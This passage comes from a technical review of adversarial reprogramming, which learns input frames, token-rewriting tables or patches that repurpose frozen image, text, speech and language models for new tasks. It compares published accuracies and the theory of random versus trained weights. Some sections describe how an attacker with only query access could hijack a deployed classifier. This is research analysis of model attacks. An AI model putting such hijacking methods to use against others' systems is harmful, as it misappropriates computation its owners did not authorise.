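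where the program sets a and b, and both start at 0. Suppose the output should be high for x = 0.5 and low for x = −0.5. At first it is 0.5 for both. For x = 0.5 only the first unit is active, so only a has any effect, and raising it lowers the loss. If the loss changes by one for each unit of output, the gradient is (−1, 0). For x = −0.5 only b has an effect, raising it increases the loss, and the gradient is (0, 1). The average is (−0.5, 0.5), nothing cancels, and r is 1. The recommended program, −sign(g), is a = 1 and b = −1, and with it the outputs become 1.5 and 0.5, as required.

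Without the max, the output would be a + b for every x. The two gradients, (−1, −1) and (1, 1), would cancel, and r would be 0, so the first-order account is consistent with the proof. If the linear model had started with a bias towards one answer, the gradients would not have cancelled completely, and a program could have lowered the loss, but only by correcting the bias.

Chung and colleagues approach the same issue through a table called a kernel matrix, which records how similarly the outputs for each pair of target examples respond to changes in the trained numbers. Their theory assumes very wide networks and guarantees a lower training error when the matrix's smallest eigenvalue is larger. For the two units with the max, the responses to a and b are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both eigenvalues are 1. Without the max, both responses are (1, 1), and the eigenvalues are 4 and 0. The zero eigenvalue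 corresponds to raising one output while lowering the other, which the task requires. Chung and colleagues also argue that the eigenvalues, and therefore the guarantee, depend on the source model's training.

### What a failed program says about ability

CWNet's 19.1% accuracy has several possible explanations. The network may compute nothing that separates Arabic digits. It may compute suitable features, but no frame can turn them into the right outputs. Or a suitable frame may exist that gradient descent didn't find. The failure would mean the network has nothing to elicit only if the first explanation is correct.

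That first case is hard to believe for MNIST, where even a linear classifier on raw pixels does well. The frozen layers would have to destroy so much of the information in the image that no classifier using their output could exceed 19% accuracy. Training a simple classifier on the activity of CWNet's last hidden layer would test this directly.

Such a test has reversed the conclusion about another network. *You Only Reprogram Once* (Li, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of reading the 1,000 output scores of a frozen ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. On Flowers102, a set of photographs of 102 kinds of flower, a learned frame with randomly paired labels reached 11.0% accuracy, while a mapping that used all 1,000 scores reached 88.0% with no learned input. On CIFAR-10, the learned frame reached 63.0% and the mapping reached 86.2%. But on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the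 learned frame did slightly better, with 73.5% against 72.3%.

The 88% means that ResNet-18's outputs contained most of the information needed to tell the flowers apart, and that the learned frame with its random labels failed to use it. A soft prompt can fail for the same reason, so its failure doesn't show that the ability is absent. But the 88% doesn't mean that ResNet-18 could already name the flowers, because the full mapping has about 102,000 numbers, which come from labelled flower pictures.

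The source task still matters a great deal. On the same target task, reprogrammed AlexNet reached 90.1% accuracy after training on photographs but only 21.8% after training on Chinese digits. Zheng and colleagues suggest that reprogramming works best when the network has learned a complicated function and the target task is simple. A large network trained on a small, simple dataset may still compute only a simple function, which would explain why AlexNet did hardly better than CWNet after learning Chinese digits. The two versions of AlexNet also had different numbers of source labels, and Zheng and colleagues leave open how much that matters. If their suggestion is right, training on photographs may have given AlexNet many varied features that a frame can switch between, rather than anything specific to digits.

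## Networks with random weights

If programs only bring out what training put into the weights, they should fail on untrained networks. Elsayed and colleagues tested this by repeating their MNIST experiment on the same six architectures with random weights. The table gives accuracies in per cent. Its last column gives the number of images, counting repeats, that they used to train each program for random weights. For trained weights, they always used 24 million images.

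| Network | Trained weights | Random weights | Images (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 97.5 | 45.4 | 20 |
| Inception V4 | 96.5 | 18.6 | 20 |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 97.4 | 11.4 | 12 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 95.3 | 10.3 | 4.8 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 96.6 | 17.6 | 4.8 |
| ResNet V2 50 | 95.0 | 93.3 | 12 |

Five of the six networks did badly. The two lowest scores, 11.35% and 10.32% before rounding, look like complete failures. Of the 10,000 MNIST test images, 1,135 are ones and 1,032 are twos, so a network would get exactly these scores by labeling every image a one or every image a two. But ResNet V2 50 came within two percentage points of its trained counterpart, even though its weights had not been trained on anything.

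Elsayed and colleagues conclude from the five poor results that the source task matters. They find this surprising, because random networks compute a rich variety of functions and other researchers have used them to generate images. So they also suggest a more mundane explanation, that random weights may be badly scaled. If each layer shrinks the signal by 10%, about 0.5% of it is left after 50 layers and less than a millionth after 150. A program made of ordinary pixel values could then hardly affect the output. Training on any task would probably correct the scale, so a trained network could be easier to reprogram for reasons unrelated to what it had learned.

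The comparison was also slightly unfair to the random networks, because their programs were trained on fewer images. The program for ResNet V2 50 was trained on two and a half times as many images as the programs for the two deeper ResNets. The number of images can't fully explain the results, though, since two of the Inception networks had more than ResNet V2 50 and still did much worse.

The untrained networks of Zheng and colleagues also failed. A random AlexNet reached 20.5% on MNIST and 28.7% on Chinese digits. A random EfficientNet scored 11.8% and 9.0%, the same as without a program. Bad scaling would explain the EfficientNet result, because if the output barely depends on the input, no frame can change which label comes first. An AlexNet trained on Chinese digits did little better on MNIST than the untrained one. It reached 21.8%, a gain of 1.3 points, which could be chance in a test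 of 1,000 images.

Results for text classifiers were more mixed. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2018) tried 15 combinations of network, source task and target task, and random weights did worse than trained ones in all of them. Random LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, scored between 50 and 52% at labelling Arabic tweets as positive or negative, which is about chance level. Yet a random convolutional network with the same design as a film-review classifier reached 84% on the same tweets, against 87% for the trained version. Neekhara and colleagues think the learned representations matter, but they also mention bad scaling as a possible cause of the random networks' lower accuracy.

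### A program for a random two-layer network

Englert and Lazić proved that programs for random networks exist, at least in a simple setting. Their network has d inputs and one hidden layer of k neurons, and its output is

N(x) = a₁ max(0, w₁ · x) + … + aₖ max(0, wₖ · x)

Each neuron j has d input weights, collected in wⱼ, and one output weight aⱼ. The input weights are random draws from a normal distribution with variance 1/d, and each output weight is 1/√k or −1/√k with equal probability. The network classifies x as +1 if N(x) is positive and −1 if negative.

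The target task, called a Bernoulli task, is a simplified version of telling apart two black-and-white digits. One fixed pattern of d pixels, each positive or negative, represents class +1, and the same pattern with all signs reversed represents class −1. Each example is the pattern for its class with each pixel's sign flipped independently with probability ½ − τ, so when τ = 0.1, about 60% of the pixels match the pattern. The noise is the only difficulty, because a weighted sum of the pixels is enough to check whether most of them match the +1 pattern.

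The program is a full-sized image p that is added to the picture x rather than placed around it, so the network receives x + p. Neuron j then computes max(0, wⱼ · x + wⱼ · p), so wⱼ · p acts as its bias. Englert and Lazić use these biases to suppress the neurons that push the output in the wrong direction.

The following made-up network has four pixels and four neurons. The pattern for +1 is (1, 1, 1, 1), the pattern for −1 is (−1, −1, −1, −1), and the output weights are 1 or −1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

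| Neuron | Input weights | Output weight | Sum for +1 pattern | Sum for −1 pattern | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 | −2 | helpful |
| B | 0, 0, −1, −1 | −1 | −2 | 2 | helpful |
| C | 1, 0, 1, 0 | −1 | 2 | −2 | unhelpful |
| D | −1, 0, 0, −1 | 1 | −2 | 2 | unhelpful |

Neuron A fires for the +1 pattern and raises the output, and B fires for the −1 pattern and lowers it. C fires for the same pattern as A but lowers the output, and D fires for the same pattern as B but raises it. Without a program, A and C cancel on the +1 pattern and B and D cancel on the −1 pattern, so the output is 0 for both.

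We want biases of 0 for A and B and −2 for C and D. Multiplying each neuron's weights by the unknown program (p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄) gives four equations:

- A: p₁ + p₂ = 0
- B: −p₃ − p₄ = 0
- C: p₁ + p₃ = −2
- D: −p₁ − p₄ = −2

The solution is p = (0, 0, −2, 2). With this program, C and D are inactive on both patterns, and the output is 2 for the +1 pattern and −2 for the −1 pattern.

The example is too small to be very robust to noise. If the first pixel of the +1 pattern flips, A's sum drops to 0 and so does the output. In a wide network, many helpful neurons with different weights together closely approximate the vote among pixels. Englert and Lazić give every unhelpful neuron the bias −√(d/m), where m is the number of unhelpful neurons. This is usually enough to keep these neurons from making the result wrong, even if some of them still have nonzero outputs.

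Englert and Lazić show that, with enough pixels, the expected accuracy can be as close to 100% as one likes. The noise and the size of the pixel values must stay within limits that depend on the width. If the width grows as d^0.8, for instance, 1/τ must grow more slowly than d^0.4 and the length of the vector x more slowly than d^0.6. Leaving constants aside, a picture with 100,000 pixels could then have a τ of around 0.01. Each pixel would agree with the pattern only 51% of the time, but together they would still identify the class almost without error. Englert and Lazić also prove a similar result for two classes that form round, overlapping clouds of points.

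The weights in this construction are random, so they contain no information about the pattern. Someone who knows both the pattern and the weights has to sort the neurons into helpful and unhelpful ones, and the program encodes the result. The network supplies a large stock of random functions, about half of which happen to push the output in the right direction. By the definitions used so far, this is new learning, even though no weights change. The theorem shows that a suitable program exists, but not that gradient descent would find one from labelled examples.

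The construction also requires that the width not exceed the number of inputs (k ≤ d), because each neuron adds an equation and each pixel of the program is one unknown. Suppose the example had a fifth neuron with input weights (1, 1, 1, 1) and output weight −1. This neuron is unhelpful, but the first four equations already determine p. The entries of p add up to 0, so the fifth neuron gets no bias. On the +1 pattern it contributes −4, and the network outputs −1 for both patterns. A different program might succeed in a network with more neurons than inputs, but Englert and Lazić leave that case to future work.

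### Long training can prevent reprogramming

Training doesn't always make a network easier to reprogram. Englert and Lazić also study what happens when the same kind of network trains for a very long time on orthogonally separable data. Data are orthogonally separable if multiplying any two examples pixel by pixel and adding up the products gives a positive total when the examples are from the same class, and a zero or negative total when they are from different classes.

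On such data, under mild conditions on the starting weights, every neuron eventually does one of three things. It turns towards a direction v₊ that is typical of the positive class, it turns towards a direction v₋ that is typical of the negative class, or it becomes negligible next to the others. However wide the network is, its answers approach those of just two neurons:

max(0, v₊ · x) − max(0, v₋ · x)

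In the example, long training on the two patterns would leave only neurons like A and B. If the target task reverses the labels, so that the all-positive pattern should give −1, it needs neurons like C and D, and none are left. A program can add one constant to v₊ · x and another to v₋ · x, but the output will still never fall when the first sum rises, or rise when the second rises. So a program can get at most one of the two patterns right.

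More generally, let c be the cosine of the angle between the target pattern and v₊ − v₋. If c is negative, then for every possible program

accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ exp(−2dτ²c²)

With 1,000 pixels, τ = 0.1 and c = −0.5, the limit is 50.3%, practically the same as guessing.

In the reversed task, the network separates the two classes well, and swapping their labels in the output mapping would solve the task. But no program can solve it while the mapping stays fixed. Reprogramming therefore fails as elicitation here, even though the trained weights contain everything the task needs.

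An experimenter who chooses the output mapping after seeing the target task can avoid this problem, because swapping the labels changes the sign of c. When the mapping is fixed in advance, Englert and Lazić's result rules out good programs for target patterns on one side of the dividing plane.

The bound is also much weaker for tasks unrelated to the source task. For a random pattern, c² is about 1/d on average, so 2dτ²c² is around 2τ², which is never more than 0.5. The limit on accuracy is then typically 80% or higher. Reprogramming would probably still work poorly if the pixels were noisy, since two sums unrelated to the pattern carry little information about it, but the bound doesn't prove this.

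Something similar may have happened to the networks that learned Chinese digits and could not be reprogrammed for Arabic ones. But the theorem doesn't cover those networks, because they had more layers, ten classes and limited training. Englert and Lazić suggest testing experimentally whether long training causes such failures.

### Random image classifiers with corrected scaling

Englert and Lazić's own experiments address the other explanation for the 2018 results, bad scaling. They used six convolutional architectures that all contain batch normalisation layers, which shift and rescale signals using a mean and a variance recorded during training. Before training, the standard software sets the mean to 0 and the variance to 1, so the layers have no effect and signals can shrink or grow from layer to layer without correction.

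Englert and Lazić therefore sent a single batch of 50 images of random pixels through each random network and had every normalisation layer record the mean and variance of its input. They then froze the whole network, including the normalisation layers, with its weights still random. Setting the normalisation statistics this way corrects the scale without giving the network any information about digits, photographs or labels.

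They then trained programs on the 60,000 MNIST training images for 20 passes, with the same fixed output mapping as in 2018. They combined digit and program in two ways. One was the frame used in 2018, with the digit taking up a fraction r of the width. The other was a blend, for which they enlarged the digit to the full size of the program and computed

v × digit + (1 − v) × program

At v ≈ 0.046 the digit makes up less than 5% of the mixture and is only faintly visible. They ran each setting five times, with new random weights each time. The table shows average test accuracies in per cent, with standard deviations for the digits. The last two columns are for harder datasets in the same format, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and Kuzushiji-MNIST (handwritten Japanese characters).

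| Network | MNIST, frame, r ≈ 0.10 | MNIST, blend, v ≈ 0.046 | Fashion, blend, v ≈ 0.046 | Kuzushiji, blend, v ≈ 0.046 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.5 ± 1.6 | 91.8 ± 3.0 | 77.0 | 75.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 67.2 ± 15.1 | 91.1 ± 1.2 | 76.2 | 63.4 |
| ResNet-101V2 | 78.3 ± 4.8 | 90.9 ± 0.7 | 76.3 | 62.1 |
| Inception-v3 | 77.3 ± 11.0 | 90.2 ± 1.4 | 74.1 | 61.5 |
| ResNet-50V2 | 77.1 ± 2.9 | 88.8 ± 1.1 | 77.2 | 60.0 |
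| ResNet-152V2 | 33.6 ± 25.9 | 72.0 ± 10.0 | 69.8 | 42.9 |

Even with a frame, most of these random networks did far better than those in the earlier experiments. The 101-layer ResNet rose from 17.6% in 2018 to 78.3%, and EfficientNet rose from 11.8%, as measured by Zheng and colleagues, to 88.5%. This is good evidence that scaling was a large part of the problem, but it isn't conclusive, because other details of the training also differed. The 50-layer ResNet fell from 93.3% to 77.1%, perhaps because its program trained on a tenth as many images. Running the same set-up with and without the noise images would isolate the effect of scaling.

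Some of the standard deviations are very large because, as Englert and Lazić explain, some runs found no useful program while the others succeeded. In the most extreme case, EfficientNet-B0 with a digit that filled 46% of the width averaged 51.5% with a standard deviation of 45 points. These runs all used the same architecture, task and weight distribution, so a single failed attempt at reprogramming is weak evidence of what an architecture can do.

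The scores look less impressive next to simpler methods. *THE MNIST DATABASE* lists a linear classifier that gets 88%. With blending at v ≈ 0.046, five of the random networks beat that by one to four points, and ResNet-152V2 fell 16 points short. A linear classifier for MNIST has 7,850 adjustable numbers, while a program for a 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528. The results show that a program can turn a random network into a digit classifier, but not that this classifier is better than one easily trained on the labelled digits without the network.

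Englert and Lazić describe these accuracies as not much lower than those of the trained networks from 2018, and suggest that training may matter less than people had thought. But this compares different methods, because the 2018 programs were frames and the scores around 90% come from blending. When both used frames, the trained networks reached 95 to 97.5%, and the random ones averaged between 34 and 89% at r ≈ 0.10. Trained networks might also score higher with blending.

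Blending probably works better for two reasons. A blended program overlaps the digit everywhere, so it shifts the response of every unit in the first layer, whereas a frame doesn't affect the units in the centre. Enlarging the digit also spreads it over the whole input. Most networks did best when the program was much stronger than the digit, which fits the theory, since a bias can silence a neuron only if it outweighs the neuron's input from the picture. EfficientNet-B0 was an exception, averaging 95.1% when the digit made up 46% of the mixture, which is as good as the trained 50-layer ResNet from 2018.

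These results all cover small greyscale images in ten classes. Elsayed and colleagues ran their control only on MNIST, so they have no comparable figures for counting squares or for CIFAR-10, where a trained network's features should be more useful. Englert and Lazić suggest next trying harder tasks and vision transformers, which apply the main architecture of language models to images.

### Training only the biases

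A program acts as a bias in the first layer, so it matters how much biases can achieve by themselves. Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, froze all the weights of a random network and trained only the biases of its hidden neurons. They proved that if the hidden layer is wide enough, training the biases can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs to any desired accuracy, with a probability as close to 1 as desired.

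The proof has three steps:

1. By a classic theorem, some ordinary network with one hidden layer approximates the function. Call it the model network.
2. A sufficiently wide random layer will, by luck, include a near copy of every neuron in the model network, with almost the same input and output weights.
3. Give each near copy the bias of the neuron it resembles, and give all other neurons biases so negative that they never fire.

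A random network needs a great many neurons before one is likely to match a given target neuron by chance. Suppose the weights are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and each weight in a copy must be within 0.05 of its target. A single weight then matches with probability 0.05, and a neuron with two inputs and one output matches with probability 1 in 8,000. For a neuron with 784 inputs and ten outputs, as in a digit classifier, the probability is about 1 in 10¹⁰³³. Williams and colleagues present the proof as showing only that some finite width is enough, and their experiments needed far fewer neurons than it implies.

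A network with 10,000 hidden neurons reached 93.4% accuracy on MNIST when only its biases were trained. Another experiment used a single network of 32,000 random neurons for seven image tasks, each with ten classes, and learned a separate set of biases for each task. Its accuracy was close to that of a fully trained network of the same size on most tasks and clearly lower only on Kuzushiji-MNIST. Each set of biases had 32,000 adjustable numbers, compared with about 25 million in the fully trained network.

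In an even more restrictive experiment, Williams and colleagues learned a mask that could only switch each of the 10,000 neurons on or off. The network still scored 91.9% on MNIST, with about 4,500 neurons left on. In one sense, the random network already contained a digit reader, because the mask added nothing to the neurons that remained. But there are 2^10,000 possible masks, and the experimenters needed the labelled digits to choose which to use. We would learn as little about training from calling this a latent ability as we did with the neuron that switched from OR to AND.

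One of their experiments also supports the scaling explanation. They trained the biases of random recurrent networks to produce a regular oscillation, and varied the typical size of the frozen weights. Below a certain size, training failed, and the output followed the first peak and then went flat. When the weights could change too, networks with a similar number of trainable parameters learned the task at every weight scale. Frozen weights that are too small can therefore prevent learning through biases even when the task is learnable.

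### What a program can set

A program has less freedom than a set of trained biases. In a fully connected first layer with weight matrix W, the program p produces the biases Wp. If there are no more neurons than inputs, some program can produce any combination of biases, which is why Englert and Lazić's construction works. With more neurons than inputs, no program can produce most combinations. In the 10,000-neuron network that Williams and colleagues trained on MNIST, the biases could vary in 10,000 independent ways, but a program covering the digit's 784 pixels could vary them in at most 784.

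The proof that biases can approximate any function doesn't carry over to programs, because it keeps the number of inputs fixed and makes the hidden layer very wide. More inputs could make up for this. If the digit had a frame of at least 10,000 pixels, random weights connected each pixel to every neuron, and pixel values were unlimited, the frame could produce any combination of biases. This is another reason to expect larger frames to help, regardless of what the network learned in training. But pixel values have a limited range, so the biases they produce could still be too small to silence the neurons that need silencing, whereas trained biases can be as large as necessary.

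A convolutional network normally applies one bias per filter at every position in the image. A program that overlaps the picture can raise a filter's response in one corner and lower it in another, which these biases can't do, though a program that only frames the picture can't do this in the centre.

Trained biases have the advantage in deeper layers because an experimenter can set them directly at every depth. A program affects these layers only through the earlier ones, and by then its effect depends on the picture. It usually can't add a chosen constant to a particular deep unit, but it can shift that unit differently for different pictures, which a constant bias can't do. Neither Englert and Lazić's theorem nor that of Williams and colleagues covers this interaction between program and picture, so the evidence about what a program can supply in deep image classifiers comes from experiments.

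## Text, speech and time series: how much the input transformation does by itself

The programs in the image experiments were the same for every picture, so they could not be used on their own to distinguish a 3 from a 7. Every step that depended on the picture had to happen inside the frozen network. Methods for text and time series often pass each input through a trained function instead, which may be able to solve most of the target task before the frozen network receives anything.

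### A table that rewrites words

A text classifier receives a list of token numbers. If 412 stands for "city" and 413 for "gold", adding 0.3 to 412 gives no token, and adding 1 gives an unrelated word. An experimenter with access to the model's internals could work with the word vectors instead, as in soft prompting, but an attacker who can only submit text can't.

In their 2018 experiments on text classifiers, Neekhara and colleagues therefore replaced addition with a learned table that rewrites target tokens as source tokens. They rejected replacing each target token with a fixed source token because it was much less accurate than the full table. They also rejected a translation network, which would have been powerful enough but could take as much computation to run as a new classifier, leaving the attacker no reason to hijack the old one.

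To choose the source token at position i, the table uses the five target tokens around that position. For each of the five places and each possible target token, it holds a score for every source token:

scores at position i = θ[1, token i+2] + θ[2, token i+1] + … + θ[5, token i−2]

A softmax turns the sums into probabilities, and the program samples one source token from them. The output mapping is fixed beforehand and pairs each target label with one source label.

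Drawing a token is an all-or-nothing choice, so backpropagation can't pass through it. When they had access to the classifier's weights, Neekhara and colleagues replaced the draw during training with a blend of all source tokens. Their method, the Gumbel-Softmax, adds random noise to the logarithms of the probabilities, divides by a number called the temperature, and applies another softmax. As the temperature falls, the blend narrows from many tokens to nearly a single one. They lowered the temperature during training so that the finished table worked with real words.

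When they had no access to the weights, they used REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that needs only the classifier's chosen label. The program samples a whole sequence and submits it to the classifier, and the reward is 1 if the label is right and −1 if it is wrong. Training makes the choices in correctly labeled sequences more likely and those in mislabeled sequences less likely. They limited the program to the 1,000 most frequent words because the film-review classifier had a vocabulary of 10,000.

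The target tasks were sorting surnames into five languages of origin, sorting questions into six types, and labelling Arabic tweets as positive or negative. Each pair of figures in the table below gives the accuracy in per cent with access to the weights, then without it. The last column is for a one-layer convolutional classifier that Neekhara and colleagues trained directly on the target task.

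| Source task | Target task | LSTM | Two-way LSTM | Convolutional | One layer, no frozen network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Surnames | 97.0 / 81.0 | 99.7 / 93.5 | 99.2 / 88.9 | 71.5 |
| Questions | Arabic tweets | 87.5 / 73.5 | 83.5 / 81.8 | 87.3 / 82.3 | 74.8 |
| Surnames | Questions | 95.2 / 68.6 | 97.2 / 95.0 | 97.6 / 71.0 | 83.8 |
| Surnames | Arabic tweets | 84.8 / 83.0 | 84.3 / 78.8 | 86.5 / 80.8 | 74.8 |
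| Film reviews | Arabic tweets | 88.3 / 80.8 | 86.8 / 83.3 | 87.0 / 84.0 | 74.8 |

With access to the weights, reprogramming was almost as accurate as the same kinds of network trained from scratch on the target task, which reached nearly 100% on surnames, 97 to 98% on questions and 87 to 89% on tweets. It also beat the one-layer classifier every time. Neekhara and colleagues conclude that the table uses features the frozen classifier had learned.

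Their examples of rewritten surnames, by contrast, suggest that the table did much of the classification itself. To sort surnames by origin, they reprogrammed a network trained to recognise question types. The table turned "Ferreiro" into a string of words that included "Who" twice, so the network classified it as a question about a person, which stood for Portuguese. "Murphy" became a string containing "world" and "city", which the network classified as a question about a place, which stood for Scottish. The network had already learned to associate "Who" with questions about a person, but the table must have captured much of the link between "Ferreiro" and Portuguese, because it put "Who" in the string.

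The table is large enough for this. For surnames it has 397,650 entries (5 × 66 × 1,205), more than 100 for each of the 3,632 training names. For Arabic tweets on the film-review classifier it has 47.75 million entries, learned from 1,600 tweets.

The one-layer classifier is a weak comparison because it may be much less capable than the table. Both look at five letters at a time, and the classifier then averages its filter's output over the whole name. If it averages the raw output, each letter contributes the same amount wherever it appears, except near the ends of the name, so the classifier only counts letters. The table's softmax is nonlinear, which lets the table respond to combinations of letters, for example by producing "Who" only where several neighbouring letters together suggest Portuguese. A fairer comparison would keep the table and replace the frozen network with a model that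 only counts the words the table produces.

The untrained networks are a partial substitute. On surname classification, a random convolutional network with a learned table reached 93.1%, six points below the trained network and more than 20 points above the one-layer classifier. A random LSTM reached only 44.3% on the same task.

### Sentences and DNA as images

In *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2021) labelled text and DNA using image classifiers trained on ImageNet. Their method learns a patch of coloured pixels for each token in the target vocabulary. To classify a sentence, it places the patches for the words in reading order on an image of 384 by 384 pixels. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the image has room for 576 words.

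To build the output mapping, they gave the classifier a blank image and ranked its labels by score. They then assigned the top labels to the target classes in turn, one at a time, until each class had ten. A target class's score was the highest score among its ten labels. Training adjusted only the patches, for up to 100,000 steps of four examples each.

A patch of 16 by 16 pixels in three colours has 768 numbers. Neekhara and colleagues used a 10,000-word vocabulary for the IMDB film reviews in 2018. A table that gives each of those words its own patch would have 7.68 million entries, about 300 for every training review. ResNet-50, one of the frozen classifiers, has 25.6 million weights.

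The supplement to the conference version of *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) includes the comparison that was missing in 2018. This comparison omits the image classifier and trains a linear layer on the average of the learned patches for all the words in a text. The table below gives the results in per cent, alongside those for ResNet-50 and for the better of two neural text classifiers trained from scratch.

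| Dataset | Task | Patches and linear layer only | Trained ResNet-50 | Random ResNet-50 | Neural classifier from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | sentiment, 2 classes | 89.9 | 93.3 | 68.5 | 95.9 |
| IMDB | sentiment, 2 classes | 87.8 | 85.6 | 81.1 | 90.0 |
| AG News | topic, 4 classes | 91.4 | 89.9 | 82.4 | 92.1 |
| DBPedia | topic, 14 classes | 97.0 | 96.3 | 30.1 | 98.1 |
| Splice | DNA, 3 classes | 50.4 | 94.5 | 48.6 | 93.3 |
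| H3 | DNA, 2 classes | 75.1 | 78.2 | 73.0 | 86.8 |

On three of the four text datasets, the patches and the linear layer were more accurate without ResNet-50 than with it. They also beat the two other convolutional classifiers on those datasets, so an attacker would gain nothing by hijacking any of the three networks to sort news by topic.

The reason is that many of these texts can be classified from single words. Averaging the patches and then applying a linear layer is the same as giving each word one score per class and averaging the scores. For two classes, one score per word is enough, say 1 for "superb" and −1 for "dull", so the 7.68 million pixel values in this set-up can do no more than 10,000 word scores could.

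The DBPedia row shows that an untrained network can be a misleading control. The patches do slightly better with no network than with the trained ResNet-50, even though the trained network beats the random one by 66 points. The random network made the patches less useful, so its score understates what the transformation can do by itself. A random network that scrambles or shrinks its input can perform far worse than no network, and the gap between random and trained weights then exaggerates how much of the task the trained weights solve.

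For DNA, the frozen network does contribute something. The Splice task is to find boundaries between two kinds of region in 60-letter sequences, and the answer depends on the order of the letters. A letter has the same patch in every position, and averaging the patches ignores order. All four trained classifiers scored between 92 and 95%, and the best, a vision transformer, beat both networks trained from scratch. The table for this task is also small, since four letters with patches of 48 by 48 pixels need only 27,648 numbers, plus a patch for padding.

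The results for Splice don't support the supplement's conclusion that the pretrained model is "essential" for tasks that depend on structure. A random Inception V3 reached 91.2%, and a trained one 95.1%. The task evidently needs something that combines letters according to their position, and a convolutional architecture does this even without training. The random ResNet-50 and EfficientNet stayed near 50%, perhaps because of bad scaling. On H3, which concerns the proteins that DNA wraps around, training mattered more for Inception V3 (80.3% trained, 64.2% random). But a simple classifier based on the frequencies of short letter combinations got 78.9%, more than the trained ResNet-50.

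Neekhara and colleagues also reprogrammed untrained vision transformers, which did better on IMDB than any trained network they reprogrammed. So for tasks that depend on keywords, an experimenter could learn almost nothing about a frozen network from reprogramming it successfully.

### Speech models on heartbeats and sensor readings

Sound is a series of numbers, so an additive program works on speech models without a table. In *Voice2Series*, Yang, Tsai and Chen (2021) started with networks trained on about 106,000 recordings to recognise 35 spoken commands, such as "yes" and "up". They placed a short time series inside a longer stretch of zeros and learned a program for the remaining positions, like the frame around a digit. They assigned several randomly chosen commands to each target class and averaged those commands' probabilities to get the probability of the class. In an electrocardiogram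 task, some commands would stand for a normal heartbeat and others for one with poor blood supply. They tested the method on 30 datasets from a standard collection and reported competitive results on 19.

This program is a constant, so it can't classify a heartbeat by itself. More complex input transformations brought no notable gain. Source training seems to have mattered, because networks of the same design worked better after training on the voice commands than on other sounds. Yang and colleagues suggest that short commands resemble short time series. If so, the trained weights contribute, although similar length is a much more superficial resemblance than one specific to heartbeats.

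They also offer a theorem of the same general form as the one Chung and colleagues found too rough. It limits the target error to the source error plus 2√K times a distance, where K is the number of source labels. The distance is between the distribution of output scores on source data and the distribution on reprogrammed target data. As stated, the theorem can't be right in general, because the two distributions can match even if individual answers are wrong. Suppose a nearly perfect source classifier gives each of two labels half the time, and the target labels are assigned by coin toss. If the reprogrammed network also gives each label half the time, the distance is zero and the theorem limits the target error to almost zero, yet half the answers are wrong.

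### How Time-LLM feeds a series to a language model

Forecasting gives the sharpest test of how much a frozen network contributes, because the network is enormous and the parts around it are small. In 2023, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *TIME-LLM*, proposed to reprogram Llama-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, to predict quantities such as electricity use and weather readings. Their method works as follows:

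1. It splits the data into single series and rescales each to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. It cuts the series into overlapping patches. A series of 96 hourly readings, with patches of 16 readings that start 8 hours apart, gives 12 patches, including one that padding at the end makes possible. A trained linear layer turns each patch into a vector.
3. It mixes the vectors of all the words in Llama's vocabulary into a much smaller set of "text prototypes". The proportions are trained.
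4. A trained attention layer compares each patch with the prototypes and replaces it with a weighted average of vectors computed from them. A patch that rises and then levels off might put most of its weight on two of the prototypes.
5. It places an ordinary written prompt in front. The prompt describes the dataset and the task and lists statistics of the series, including its minimum, maximum, median and trend and the five time lags at which it most resembles itself.
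6. The frozen Llama processes everything. The method discards the outputs for the prompt, and a trained linear layer turns the rest into the forecast.

The prototypes are meant to keep the input close to the text Llama was trained on. Jin and colleagues describe them as phrases, such as "short up" and "steady down", that together characterise a patch. But training adjusts the mixing proportions to reduce forecasting error, and that doesn't require the mixtures to mean anything in English.

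Jin and colleagues give two different accounts of what the reprogramming does. They write of activating the model's ability to understand time series, which is elicitation. They also say that this ability isn't naturally present after pretraining, and that their framework offers a way of "imbuing large models with new capabilities beyond their original pre-training", which would be new learning.

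A simpler possibility is that Llama has no such ability before or after reprogramming. Suppose electricity use follows a daily cycle, so that today's reading at 3 p.m. is a good forecast for tomorrow's. A linear layer can make this forecast by putting a weight of 1 on the reading 24 hours earlier and 0 on all others. Time-LLM has one trained linear layer before Llama and another after it. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to the vector it received, so much of the input can reach the output. Llama may then need to do little more than pass the information through. It doesn't even have to find the daily cycle, because Time-LLM calculates the most important lags with ordinary code and writes them into the prompt.

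Jin and colleagues report that Time-LLM outperformed specialised forecasting models, especially when training data were scarce. These comparisons can show that the whole system forecasts well, but not which part is responsible.

### Taking the language model out

In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) removed the language model from three such systems and trained what was left. One was Time-LLM. The other two, CALF and OneFitsAll, aren't pure reprogramming, because training also adjusts small parts of their language model, the older GPT-2, or adds weights to it.

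For each system they built three reduced versions. The first sends the encoded series straight to the output layer. The second replaces the language model with a single attention layer, and the third replaces it with a single transformer block. Both replacements start from random weights and are trained with the rest of the system. They used 13 datasets. Eight are standard in the field and cover electrical transformer temperatures, influenza cases, weather, road traffic and electricity use. The other five cover exchange rates, Covid deaths, taxi rides, cash withdrawals and economic indices. They measured mean absolute error and mean squared error on each dataset, which makes 26 comparisons for each system.

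The table gives the number of comparisons in which Tan and colleagues report that at least one reduced version had a lower error than the full system. The last column covers only the version that removes the language model without replacing it, and is based on their averaged results.

| System | Language model | Trained inside it | Some reduced version better | Plain removal better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
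| Time-LLM | Llama | nothing | 26 of 26 | 16 of 26 |
| CALF | GPT-2 | position vectors, LoRA weights | 22 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| OneFitsAll | GPT-2 | position vectors, normalisation | 19 of 26 | 13 of 26 |

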